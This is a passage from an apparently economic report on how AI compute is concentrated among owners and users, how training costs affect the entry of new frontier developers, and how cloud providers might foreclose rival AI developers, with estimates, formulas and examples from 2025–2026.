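The 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million. If OpenAI did mean total power, the estimate would be just over 1 million. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million, which falls within that interval and makes the lower estimate less likely.

The evidence for the other developers is weaker. The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of Google's chips were installed and running and that Google DeepMind used 46% of those, with a plausible range of a third to two thirds. Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assigns about half of Meta's running compute to Meta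 Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its leading models, and calls this estimate rough.

Epoch AI gives these totals for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,740,000 | 1,250,000–2,190,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,580,000 | 1,010,000–2,550,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 840,000–1,720,000 | Amazon, Google |
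| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1,000,000 | 610,000–1,640,000 | Meta |
| xAI | 620,000 | 550,000–700,000 | xAI |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million chips. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimates that if the delay is three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. With a six-month delay, only 12 million were running and their share would be 51%, although a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. The five therefore probably used less than half of the running chips. Their share might be another five points higher if it included the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers.

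Nobody has a full breakdown of who uses the rest of the compute. Recommendation systems at Google and Meta use a large part of it. Other likely users are smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and people working on image generation, biology or robotics.

The concentration index is much lower for users than for owners. Google used about 14% of the compute that was running and Meta about 11%, including their recommendation systems and other internal work. OpenAI used another 11%, Anthropic 7% and xAI 4%. These five shares contribute about 520 points to the index, and the total is below 800 if no other user had more than 5%.

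This low figure is for a market that includes both chips that rank Instagram videos and chips that train Claude. If the market is only the five developers in the table, their shares are 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10%, and the index is about 2,200. The lowest possible index for five firms is 2,000. The choice of market accounts for most of the difference between 800 and 2,200, and Sastry and colleagues' claim that the holders of compute face few competitors is much more plausible for frontier models than for AI in general.

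### How much of it is for training

Nearly all of these figures combine training, experiments and inference, and companies reveal little about the split. OpenAI divided its compute evenly between inference and research in 2025, which implies that it had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of the year. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips working together could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about 16 days. Final training runs therefore need only a modest part of a leading developer's compute. The largest run that Meta disclosed in 2025, for its Llama 4 Behemoth model, used 32,000 H100s, about an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates Meta's laboratory had at the start of that year.

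Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If it divided its chips the same way, it had at least 600,000 H100-equivalents for that work at the end of the year, and was probably closer to OpenAI in research compute than their shares of the AI services market suggest. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. Epoch AI finds that hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half of its machine-learning compute served the cloud business, because that would leave only a tenth for search, advertising and all consumer use of Gemini. So there is no reliable index of training compute alone.

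### Leases and spending in 2026

SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026 and in May leased all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI built to train Grok, to xAI's competitor Anthropic. The lease also covers part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, though either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

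SpaceX had technical reasons to rent out Colossus 1. It had struggled with slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). By the time of the rental, SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to a passage of its share prospectus that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes.

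By October the two companies had extended the arrangement several times, and Anthropic could buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). SpaceX also rents compute to Reflection AI, a start-up, for $150 million a month. Google, which owns more chips than anyone else, was to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026.

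Epoch AI presumes that the GPUs Google is renting are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If so, they amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and the rent is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. In August 2025, three-year contracts cost between $1.30 and $1.60 per hour. At that rate, Google agreed to pay roughly three times as much, which suggests that large blocks of ready chips had become scarce.

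These leases change the ranking of users more than the ranking of owners. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites in mid-2026, and an index of owners counts all of them as SpaceX's. After Anthropic leased Colossus 1, about 1.1 million remained for SpaceX's own AI laboratory, and Google's lease would reduce that to about 0.8 million until Colossus 2 grows.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $5.0 billion of the quarter's spending was for short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than compute under long contracts. SpaceX received almost the same amount that quarter from its largest customer,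 which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic. If both figures describe the same deal, about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter went to the owner of a competing AI laboratory.

Anthropic has also made long-term commitments to three hyperscalers. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Together these sums are a little under a third of Anthropic's total spending commitments. In the first half of 2026 it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

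Some newer leases bypass the large cloud companies. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips from them. Forlini reports that Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it. If the programme grows as planned, the large cloud companies could own a smaller share of compute while Anthropic uses a larger share.

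Hyperscalers also rent from other companies. Meta has signed contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again. A developer may therefore run a model on chips rented from a company that does not own them, and neither index would show this intermediary.

### How fast the leading developers' share could grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used between 15 and 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI offers a simple illustration of where that could lead. Suppose the two have 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

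share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles when (4/3)^*t* = 2, or after *t* = ln 2 ÷ ln (4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. It would reach 84% after five years and pass 100% after about five and a half, which is impossible, so two growth rates that start this far apart have to converge within a few years.

The result is sensitive to the growth rates. If the two developers' computing power grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would take four and a half years to double. The latest data suggest it could double sooner. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock of computing power also came to grow 2.5-fold a year, and the two developers still quadrupled theirs, their share would double in under eighteen months.

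Several things could stop OpenAI and Anthropic earlier. Much of the remaining compute is under long contracts or does profitable work for its owner, so the two companies would have to outbid the present users. Meta has little reason to give up chips that bring in advertising revenue. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting a GPU had already risen by about 30% that year, and Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely cause.

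The supply of new chips is another limit. Companies were on course to invest almost $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. Once the two developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can quadruple their own only if the world's total also quadruples. To sustain that growth, investment would have to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Further growth also depends increasingly on borrowing, because the five hyperscalers were already on track to spend more on capital projects than their businesses brought in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

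The developers also need enough revenue to pay for the compute. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's compute bill rose by 77% from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue rose by 47%. Compute now costs Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $895 billion in total, but about $214 billion of that is for deals that can be cancelled or that depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier can borrow the money to build.

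If the two developers keep gaining, ownership and use of compute will become more similarly concentrated. Five companies would own most of the chips, and two of their customers would use most of them. Each side would then have few large trading partners to choose from, so it is unclear which would have more bargaining power.

### Nvidia and TSMC

Fewer companies design and make AI chips than own or use them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That share of about 65% adds more than 4,200 points to a concentration index on its own, over three times the entire index for ownership. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* covers the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's site, where developers share models. Many of the leading developers had trained at least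 one model on Nvidia chips, while few besides Google had used its TPUs.

Google and Amazon can partly avoid Nvidia by designing their own chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the main AI chips of all three companies, as well as AMD's. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. In 2025, packaging and high-speed memory, not processors, limited how many AI chips the industry could produce, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A new cloud company can therefore increase the number of owners without increasing the number of chips, because the chips it gets from TSMC's limited output would otherwise go to another buyer.

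## Whether the cost of compute keeps new developers out

At the end of 2025, five developers used somewhere between two fifths and half of the world's running AI compute. Whether others can join them depends largely on how much a newcomer has to spend before it sells anything. Sastry and colleagues assume that capable AI takes a great deal of compute, and infer that the companies able to pay for it face few competitors. Their argument is much stronger for the best models at any given time than for models that are good but not the best.

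### Training as a fixed cost

Training a model is a fixed cost because the developer pays it once, however many people use the model. Serving the model is a variable cost because each answer takes more chip time. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) also lists data, skilled staff and infrastructure among the fixed costs. Adapting a finished model to a specific use, such as working with a hospital's treatment records, adds a much smaller fixed cost, and the customer often already has the necessary data.

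High fixed costs favour large sellers. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for every million tokens (pieces of text about as long as a syllable) that its GPT-4o model wrote. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that this was probably close to the cost of producing them. Suppose such a model cost $500 million to train. If the developer sells 10 trillion tokens, training adds $50 to the cost of each million, for a total of $60. If it sells 1,000 trillion, training adds only 50 cents, for a total of $10.50. A newcomer with an equally good model and a hundredth of the sales would have to charge nearly six times as much to break even.

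Most published figures for single training runs are a few years old. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, cost over $100 million, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute behind Google's Gemini Ultra later that year. The leading developers have since become more secretive, but it is possible to put a rough price on Grok 4 from its estimated size of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, the run would take:

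5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds ≈ 350 million chip-hours

Renting the chips costs between $450 million and $560 million at August 2025 prices for three-year contracts, which were $1.30 to $1.60 per chip per hour. It costs about $1.6 billion at the roughly $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX.

Staying at the frontier costs far more than even the higher figure. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $6 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers, and it would have needed to spend most of that even with far fewer users. A newcomer that hopes to keep up should therefore expect to spend around $12 billion a year on compute for research, and more if the leaders keep raising their budgets.

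### How many developers a market can support

A standard economic model shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Suppose *n* firms sell the same product, each at a variable cost of *c* per unit, and each decides how much to produce. The price falls as their total output *Q* rises: price = *a* − *bQ*. When every firm has chosen the output that suits it best, given what the others produce, each sells (*a* − *c*) ÷ *b*(*n* + 1) units and makes (*a* − *c*) ÷ (*n* + 1) on each. Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

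profit per firm = *M* ÷ (*n* + 1)², where *M* = (*a* − *c*)² ÷ *b*

*M* measures the size of the market. If every firm also has to pay a fixed cost *F*, new firms enter as long as they can earn at least *F*, and entry stops near:

*n* + 1 = √(*M* ÷ *F*)

If *M* is $3,600 million and *F* is $100 million, the square root of *M*/*F* is 6, so the market supports five firms, each earning exactly the $100 million it needs. A sixth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to about $73 million. If the fixed cost rises to $400 million, the market supports only two firms. If the market also quadruples, to $14,400 million, it supports five again.

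The number of firms a market can support rises slowly as the market grows relative to the fixed cost. A new firm takes customers from the others and also pushes down the price, so each firm's profit is inversely proportional to the square of *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of firms. For the market to support eleven firms instead of five, the ratio of market size (*M*) to fixed cost (*F*) has to quadruple.

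Korinek and Vipra argue that the rising cost of frontier AI models reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while better models make the market larger. They could not tell whether the cost or the market would grow faster. Anthropic's compute bill grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but that is only one quarter, and the bill includes the cost of serving customers.

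In the model, firms choose quantities, which is a reasonable assumption for companies that rent their chips years ahead and can serve only as many people as those chips allow. If they have chips to spare and their AI models are interchangeable, they may compete on price instead. Each then undercuts the others until the price barely covers the cost of serving users, leaving nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this in 2024.

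Competition this fierce can last only while somebody pays for the losses. Korinek and Vipra compare it to the early years of digital platforms, when many firms entered, lost money for years in the hope of dominating later, and then mostly disappeared. Some AI developers have already stopped competing at the frontier. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own large model, and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal. Two other start-ups, Adept and Character.ai, later made similar deals. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for all three.

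### When developers choose their own fixed costs

In the model above, the fixed cost is a given amount, but developers choose how much to spend on training. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that if a firm can win customers by spending more on quality or advertising, a larger market makes that spending more worthwhile. Fixed costs then rise with the market, so growth need not bring in more firms.

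If competition pushes every developer to spend a ninth of the market's size, *M*, on training, each spends 400 when *M* is 3,600, and two developers survive. If the market quadruples, each spends 1,600 and there is still room for only two.

Sutton tested the idea on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. For products such as salt and sugar, where advertising has little effect, larger markets tended to be less concentrated. Where firms competed through heavy advertising, a few could dominate even a very large market.

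Frontier AI looks more like the second group. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for over a decade. They add that scaling laws make this spending less risky, because a developer can predict roughly how much a larger training run will improve its model.

The main argument that training costs are too small to keep new developers out omits most of the cost of research. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, against expected OpenAI revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. It concludes that fixed costs of this size don't shut anyone out. The paper is right that the ratio of cost to demand matters more than the dollar amount. But OpenAI used about as much compute for research as for serving,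 so its research compute probably cost about $5 billion too. After paying for both, it would have about $3 billion left for salaries and everything else.

It also gives large developers a considerable advantage. A competitor with the same research budget and half as many customers would pay 50% more for compute per customer. Goldstein and Salib attribute frontier companies' losses mostly to investment in research and growth, which they expect to pay off. It may, but a company that stopped investing would soon fall behind the frontier, so research should be counted in the fixed cost.

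Sutton's mechanism works only if customers will switch to whichever product is better. If a law firm, a game studio and a call centre want quite different things from a model, no developer can win all three by outspending rivals on general ability, and smaller companies have room to specialise.

### The natural-monopoly argument

Some scholars go further and argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, if *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, then however two firms divide that quantity between them:

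*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

If each firm has a fixed cost *F* and a constant variable cost per unit, two firms always spend *F* more than one firm would to produce the same output. In the example with a fixed cost of 100, five firms spend 400 more than one would. Vipra and Korinek accept that a single producer would be the most efficient arrangement, because several developers duplicate each other's training, but it would also have great power over its customers.

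In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania made an early case for viewing AI as a natural monopoly. Training takes a lot of computation and answering a query takes little, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as queries increase. Narechania added that the first application also collects data from its users before any competitor can, and uses the data to improve. He conceded that the fixed costs of software were "not all that high" next to those of a power plant and an electric grid. That was fair in 2022, but the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion, as much as many large power stations.

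Vipra and Korinek reached a more limited conclusion in 2023, when they expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition behind them. GPT-4 was then well ahead of all other models. When they revised the paper in November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people pick the better of two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI's best model would beat Google's only 55% of the time, and the fourth-placed developer's 58% of the time.

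Korinek and Vipra kept their earlier analysis of costs but now called competition fierce and monopoly a future risk. Their data show that developers who catch up in quality do not immediately gain customers. OpenAI's models had 69% of the generative AI market at the end of 2023, including sales through Microsoft, and Korinek and Vipra expect users' inertia to protect the market leader.

RAND's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024) lists five conditions that point to a natural monopoly: a uniform product, economies of scale, economies of scope (savings from making several products together), sunk costs and network effects. The evidence for economies of scale is strong. The evidence for economies of scope is also strong, since the same model can plan a holiday and check computer code. The other three conditions are more doubtful.

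A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. AI chips keep much of their value to other developers, at least while they are new, unlike nineteenth-century railway track, which had almost no other use. SpaceX, for example, leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A failed developer cannot recover the money it has already spent on chip time, electricity and salaries, but it may be able to sell or lease any chips it owns. Entry is therefore less risky than the large sums involved suggest, provided that demand for chips stays high.

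Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, are weak here because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Narechania's point about user data is more serious, but Goldstein and Salib argue that newer training methods have made such data less important. Models now improve largely through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems in virtual environments and a program checks their answers. If so, a newcomer can manage with fewer users but still needs at least as much compute. Vipra and Korinek had already noted that developers need more computing power when they replace scarce human data with simulations and generated text, which makes it harder for newcomers to enter.

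Whether AI models are a uniform product depends on the buyer. The leading models are close substitutes for summarising an email, but a programmer may care a great deal which one can finish a long task. If models differ in ways that customers value, a second developer does more than repeat the first one's work.

Goldstein and Salib also point out that an industry with large fixed costs can still support several firms if each eventually runs out of capacity. A developer can copy its model endlessly, but it has a limited number of chips to run the copies on. If the leader has to rent costly short-term capacity, as Anthropic did in 2026, a competitor with spare chips may be able to serve additional customers more cheaply.

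History also gives the critics some support. In 2017 Google had the money and the data centres, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design on which nearly all language models now rely. OpenAI and then Anthropic still overtook it, though with money from large technology companies. Elon Musk's xAI was founded in March 2023 and had a model in the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this to show that the frontier is open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", but few founders have Musk's access to capital.

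*The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, a competition-law commentary in Truth on the Market, describes lasting market power and demonstrable harm as still "elusive" several years into the boom. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that the OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Both observations count against a monopoly today, but they don't settle whether the market will support as many frontier developers in ten years, because new entrants and price cuts would also be expected before a shake-out.

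### The cost of catching up

A new developer can sell a model that isn't as good as the best one. Goldstein and Salib's strongest argument is that matching an existing model costs much less than building a leading one. They cite an estimate that, every eight months, better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was far better than the original GPT-4, for just over $5 million.

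If training costs halved every eight months, the $100 million cost of training GPT-4 would have fallen to about $18 million in the roughly 20 months before DeepSeek released V3, so DeepSeek did much better than the trend. But its figure covers only the final training run and leaves out the research that made the run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now train a model like V3 for about $5 million. New developers can do this, but they would be matching a model that is two years old by December 2026.

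Goldstein and Salib describe a model that matches the frontier "six months later" as cheap to train. Their own halving time implies much smaller savings over such a short period:

cost after six months = 2^(−6/8) ≈ 59% of what the leader paid

If the leader spent $1 billion, a follower six months behind would still need almost $600 million to catch up. After two years, it would need an eighth as much as the leader spent, or $125 million. DeepSeek's low cost is therefore better evidence about catching up over a year or two than over six months, unless followers have a cheaper way of learning from the leader.

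A new developer can catch up at lower cost through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early open model trained on a closed model's output. The leader has already paid to learn how to produce good answers, and the follower gets examples of them for the price of querying the leader's model. Distillation is better suited to catching up than to overtaking, because the follower needs a stronger model to learn from. The leader can also hinder distillation by closing suspicious accounts or hiding its model's reasoning.

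Falling training costs help leading developers as well as new ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and everyone can get a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

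Suppose a university has $10 million for training and a frontier developer has $1 billion, and a new method halves the compute needed for any result. The university can now train a model that used to cost $20 million, and the developer can train one that used to cost $2 billion. The university can do things it could not do before, but the developer still has a hundred times as much effective compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect the largest investors in compute to discover new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread to developers with less compute.

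A hundredfold advantage in compute may produce only a modest advantage in performance. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated that the exponent relating a model's error to its training compute was about 0.05. At that rate, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have an error about 12% higher, and one trained with a hundredth about 26% higher. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that because of these diminishing returns, models trained on small budgets will eventually approach the performance of the best.

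Diminishing returns in prediction need not mean diminishing returns in revenue, though, because the size of the error is a poor measure of what customers will pay for. A small improvement in average prediction may let a model finish a day's programming without a mistake that ruins the result, and a customer might pay many times more for that.

According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, roughly matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. The result may not hold on other benchmarks, and developers of small models can concentrate on the abilities that common tests measure. Still, a non-profit with a fraction of xAI's resources built a model good enough to compare with Grok 4, so Sastry and colleagues' premise about compute is too strong for models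 behind the frontier.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run or adapt an open-weight model, so companies can build on one without paying for the original training. How much this weakens the leaders depends on how far behind the best open models are. Goldstein and Salib put the gap at about six months. In October 2026 Epoch AI found a similar gap in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The gap may differ for other abilities.

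A six-month lead can be worth a lot in a fast-growing market. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 implies revenue of about $17 billion, more than ten times the $1.6 billion calculated above for Grok 4's training run. The leading developers can therefore earn back the cost of a run before a free model catches up, though the rest of their research is harder to pay for.

Developers that trail the leaders earn far less. China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open-weight models, have about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices in China and foreign customers' distrust of Chinese suppliers are surely among the other causes. But such a large gap would be hard to explain if a model six months behind were nearly as good for most paying customers.

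A free model brings in no direct revenue to train the next one, so the supply of open models depends on companies with another source of income or patient investors. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and was late to the market for language models. If a few such companies stopped releasing their best models, the gap between open and closed models could quickly widen.

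The leaders' own models could also widen their lead. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the laboratory with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That shows how heavily OpenAI now relies on AI for its research, but not yet that the leaders are moving further ahead. Other developers can use coding agents too, but usually not the leaders' unreleased models.

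### Four possible markets

The number of developers that survive depends only partly on the price of a training run. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios based on how much capital it takes to build a competitive model and how interchangeable models become.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who is likely to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | yes | low | companies that build applications and reach customers |
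| Brent Crude AI | yes | high | owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | no, in specialised fields | low | companies with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | no | high | the frontier developers |

In Generic AI, the fixed cost falls so far that many developers can enter. Brent Crude AI is named after a type of crude oil that is much the same whoever sells it but expensive to extract. The entry model fits this scenario best, because chips limit each developer's capacity just as wells limit an oil producer's. Sutton's mechanism breaks down in Specialized Frontiers, since no single developer can win every field by spending more on a general model. In Big AI the mechanism operates fully, and each generation of models takes more capital than the last.

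The market at the end of 2026 looks closest to the Big AI scenario. Frontier research budgets run to billions of dollars a year, and customers pay the leading developers far more than they pay developers a few months behind. The market could move towards Brent Crude AI if customers stop noticing the difference between the leaders' models and those of their rivals, or towards Generic AI if training a competitive model also becomes much cheaper. Gahntz considers the outcome unsettled and argues that only Big AI would justify investors' very high valuations of the frontier developers. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four scenarios.

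## How owners of compute can favour or exclude rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and several of the companies they rent from also sell AI models. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses its control over something rivals need, or over their route to customers, to weaken them or shut them out. Competition authorities that suspect foreclosure usually ask whether the supplier can exclude rivals, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether competition would suffer or customers would still have plenty of good alternatives.

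A cloud company may sell its own AI model, own a stake in one outside developer and rent chips to a rival developer. Its ability to exclude the rival depends on whether the rival can get chips elsewhere. The company's share of the world's compute does not determine this. Google owned a quarter of that compute at the end of 2025, but it cannot exclude a rival if other owners have chips to spare. A cloud company with 4% can seriously harm a rival that needs 50,000 linked chips next month if no other owner has that many available.

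### When exclusion pays

If the cloud company cuts the rival off, it loses the rent but can let the chips to somebody else. It also gains some of the customers that the rival can no longer serve:

gain from exclusion = *S* × *d* × *m* − (*R* − *A*)

*S* is the value of the sales the rival loses, *d* is the share of those sales that goes to the cloud company's own model, and *m* is the profit on each dollar of that share. *R* is the profit from renting the chips to the rival, and *A* is the profit from renting them to the next-best tenant.

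Suppose chips are plentiful and the cloud company earns $1,000 million a year by renting them to the rival. If it excluded the rival, many of those chips would stand idle and the rest would earn $200 million. The rival would quickly find chips elsewhere and lose only $500 million of sales. A fifth of those sales would go to the cloud company's model, at a profit of 50 cents per dollar, which would bring in $50 million. The cloud company would lose $800 million in rent to gain $50 million in profit, so it does better to keep the rival as a customer.

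Now suppose chips are scarce. Another tenant would pay almost as much as the rival, so *A* is $950 million and the cloud company loses only $50 million of rent by excluding the rival. The rival cannot replace the chips and loses $2,000 million of sales. A fifth of those sales go to the cloud company and bring it $200 million, so it gains $150 million a year from exclusion. The shortage alone has made exclusion profitable, since the cloud company owns no more chips than before and its model is no more attractive.

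A cloud company's stakes in developers also affect whether exclusion is profitable. If the lost sales went to the partner and the cloud company owned 20% of it, its share of the profit would be only $40 million, and exclusion would no longer pay. A stake in the rival is a stronger deterrent. At the same profit rate, the rival loses $1,000 million, so a 15% stake in it would cancel the gain. Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, which gives them a reason to keep supplying it.

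The calculation covers a single year, so it omits longer-term effects. A rival that runs out of chips at the wrong moment may never catch up, which strengthens the incentive to exclude it, but other customers may leave a provider that has cut one off. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX rented large amounts of compute to Anthropic in 2026, when chips were scarce. SpaceX likely did so because *d* was low, meaning that few of Claude's customers would have moved to Grok.

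Harming one developer does not necessarily harm competition. Customers would hardly notice the loss of one developer if a dozen others sold something similar, but they would notice it at the frontier, where about five companies compete.

### The levers

A cloud company can disadvantage a rival in subtler ways than cutting it off. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, provides the best public evidence of these methods. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents about their partnerships. The documents run to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" company did something, so readers cannot link many of the findings to a particular deal.

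| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's reported commitment to spend on the investor's cloud | "billions" | at least $4 billion | at least $3 billion |

**Capacity.** A cloud company that wants to hold back a rival takes less risk by delaying its access to chips than by refusing it, because a developer that has to wait six months can't easily tell a real shortage from a pretext. In late 2023, developers reported waits of several months on the major clouds. One of the three cloud companies wrote that year that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed GPUs in short bursts and could not sign long contracts. A cloud company also wrote that a few large customers on steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and that this drove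 hoarding. Neither document describes a plan to hurt rivals. During a shortage, a cloud company with no AI model of its own would also prefer large, long-term customers, which would leave start-ups no better off.

**Pricing.** If a rival pays a cloud company $6 in rent to produce a million tokens, and the cloud company sells its own model's tokens at $7 a million, the rival can match that price only by leaving itself $1 for research, salaries and everything else. Economists call this a margin squeeze. The FTC staff found that some of the cloud companies' AI partners received much larger discounts than certain advertised ones. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU rentals for a three-year commitment. But the staff did not collect the prices that other large customers negotiate in private, so the partners may have received only what any customer of their size would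 get.

From 2019, OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. Such a clause keeps the developer from using other cloud companies' chips and keeps those companies from winning a very large customer that would help them grow. Some contracts also had parity clauses. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before it was available on its investor's cloud, or reserve a substantially better version for customers who bought directly. This removed the developer's best way to draw business away from its investor.

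When Amazon first invested $4 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Much of the money therefore returns to Amazon as revenue. One company publicly said that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract, but the documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked. The commitment also makes it hard for another cloud to compete. A developer that has promised $4 billion and spent $3 billion owes the last billion anyway, so its next billion dollars' worth of compute is in effect free if it stays, whereas it would have to pay extra to use a competing cloud.

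Switching cloud providers is slow even when no contract prevents it. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after agreeing to do so. Developers often have to rewrite software to move it from one company's chips to another's, and in 2024 Amazon's and Google's chips were available only in their own clouds.

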